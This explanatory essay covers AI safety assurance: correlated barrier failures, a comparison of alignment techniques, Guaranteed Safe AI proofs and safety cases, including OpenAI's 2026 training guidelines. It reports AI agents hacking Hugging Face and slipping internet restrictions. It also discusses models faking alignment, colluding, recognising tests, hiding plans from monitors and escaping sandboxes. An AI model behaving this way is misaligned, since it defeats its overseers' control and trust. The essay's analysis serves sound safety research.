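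If two barriers each fail in 1% of cases, including 0.1% in which a shared cause disables both, they fail together about 11 times as often as independent barriers would. Adding a third barrier with the same weakness would lower the joint failure rate only from 0.108% to 0.1001%, whereas three independent barriers would fail together once in a million cases.

Developers can look for shared causes of failure by testing the second barrier on the cases that got past the first. If it stops only half of them, its 1% failure rate on other cases understates how often both barriers will fail. Copies of one model are especially unlikely to fail independently, because they have the same weights and a request that misleads one will probably mislead many.

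AI companies rely heavily on this kind of redundancy, which engineers call defence in depth. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists it among the company's principles and describes stacking interventions "to create safety through redundancy".

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far the available techniques share weaknesses. They judged seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them:

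- the technique costs so much that developers skip it;
- capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- AI systems collude;
- narrow training causes emergent misalignment;
- judging a task is not much easier than doing it;
- models generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that defeat it | Unclear |
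|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates them | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns of internal activity | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the results | 2 | 0 |
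| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but does not act | 1 | 2 |

The first three need few extra resources and fit easily into present training methods, but all three fail under five of the conditions. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because they both fail only under dangerous generalisation. Every other technique in the table except Scientist AI also fails under that condition.

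Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and its entries are judgements that are not based on measured failure rates. Their text and table also disagree in places. For example, they mark iterated amplification in the table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. Their results can help researchers choose which combinations to study, but they do not give the probability that any combination fails.

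### Guaranteed Safe AI

Many AI researchers want stronger evidence than a stack of imperfect techniques. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose seventeen authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
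- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof or bound showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For example, suppose an AI controls the burner under a pressure vessel. In the world model, pressure rises by at most 0.2 bar a minute with the burner on and does not rise with it off. Under the specification, pressure must never exceed 1.1 bar. If the AI checks the gauge every minute and always turns the burner off when the reading is above 0.8 bar, the pressure can reach at most 1.0 bar. The proof holds however the AI uses the burner when the reading is 0.8 bar or below.

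Without a world model, a verifier could show only that certain inputs lead to certain outputs, such as that a high reading sends a signal to the burner. It could not show the effect on the pressure, which is the outcome people care about. The guarantee can also take weaker forms, including an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot provide such a guarantee. Users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of testing. A model could also contain a planted trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. Even a long safety record may not hold if conditions change. After a self-driving car has covered a million miles safely, for example, other drivers may get used to it and drive more aggressively around it. An AI may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

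They also write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding later lowered the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Theory probably deserves only part of the credit, since materials and inspection improved too.

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig, replying to Omohundro's *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics and engineering* (2024), objected that proofs apply only to a formal model and every model is wrong to some extent, so it is unclear what a proof guarantees. In the burner example, a blocked outlet might let the pressure rise by 0.4 bar in a minute. The pressure could then reach 1.2 bar even though the proof contained no mistake.

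Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to err on the side of caution where feasible, as engineers do when they assume the steel is weak. This works well for a pressure vessel, because people can measure how fast pressure rises, but it is much harder for an AI that talks to people. If the model includes the possibility that almost any sentence might lead someone to cause harm, the verifier will reject almost everything the AI could say, but a less cautious model may leave out a reaction that leads to harm.

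The specification has a similar weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to define formally, though they cite theoretical proposals for doing so. Dung and Mai add that a definition may not cover every catastrophe. They also say that developers may not use a provably safe system if it performs worse than its rivals.

The proposal is still mainly a research programme. In 2025, Bengio and others developed one version, Scientist AI, which would combine a model of the world with a system that answers questions about it. Developers would have to train its long-term form from scratch. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be substantially less capable than ordinary language models for the foreseeable future. No developer seems to have given a general-purpose model a guarantee of this kind.

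### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that argues step by step, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This standard is less demanding than proof. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

For example, a developer might claim that a training run will not damage outside computers. It could argue that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors would notice an attempt, and that someone would stop the run in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge each one separately. The reviewer can also ask whether one cause could make all three false.

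The overview *Safety Cases* describes several types of argument, which differ in how much they depend on the inside of the model:

| Argument | Evidence | Is the evidence macroscopic? |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability to cause the harm | Tests of its capabilities | Yes |
| People would notice harmful actions and prevent the harm | Monitoring and tests of the safeguards | Mostly |
| People understand the model well enough to certify its outputs | Interpretability | No |
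| Training gave the model the intended goal | The training process and how models generalise from it | Partly |

OpenAI took up the idea after its own agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In September another agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to question a public chatbot. On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" for this documentation, and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

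The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical guidelines, which cover training but not the use of finished models:

- **Alignment training.** Developers review the training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks, and track whether models recognise tests.
- **Containment.** They attack their own sandboxes (the isolated environments in which models run) using partly trained versions of the model, and close any gaps.
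- **Monitoring.** They watch for misaligned actions during the run, with alerts that can pause it automatically, and store records that nobody can alter.

Most of the evidence for containment and monitoring is macroscopic. Developers can count escapes from a sandbox or measure what share of staged misbehaviour a monitor catches without explaining what any of the model's neurons do. But some monitors rely on the model's internal activity, and OpenAI's research list includes work on detecting policy violations this way.

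The advice on alignment training depends more on assumptions about how training shapes behaviour. OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its plans, which would make monitors that read the reasoning less useful.

Achiam's advice is most convincing for the sandbox, because people wrote its software, can specify what it must block, and can inspect every part. Byrnes's objections apply mainly to the model inside, though the sandbox still has to contain a model that may become better at escaping.

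By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and several layers of protection. The company concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and that frontier training should have no live internet access. It also had teams of its strongest models try to break out, which is a demanding test only if those models perform as well as they can.

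Critics doubt that the guidelines add up to a safety case. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought full implementation would put developers far ahead of where they were but still not be enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about relying on the lists of remaining risks that the guidelines ask developers to make. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it, much as engineers investigate near misses. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety assurance specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found significant limitations in how alignment researchers construct safety cases.

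High-reliability engineering also depends on organisations, and Byrnes doubts that AI companies have the ability, culture, time or even desire to practise it. OpenAI has since paused training and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did worse than its predecessor in alignment tests, which counts against the doubt about desire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI has also begun to let four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company.

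Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that people can make the risks of AI very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes this as a belief in "operational excellence" combined with moderate caution. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems in practice, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for what the company is trying to build. Careful operation can keep a known safeguard working, but developers would still lack a model of how an AI will behave in untested conditions.
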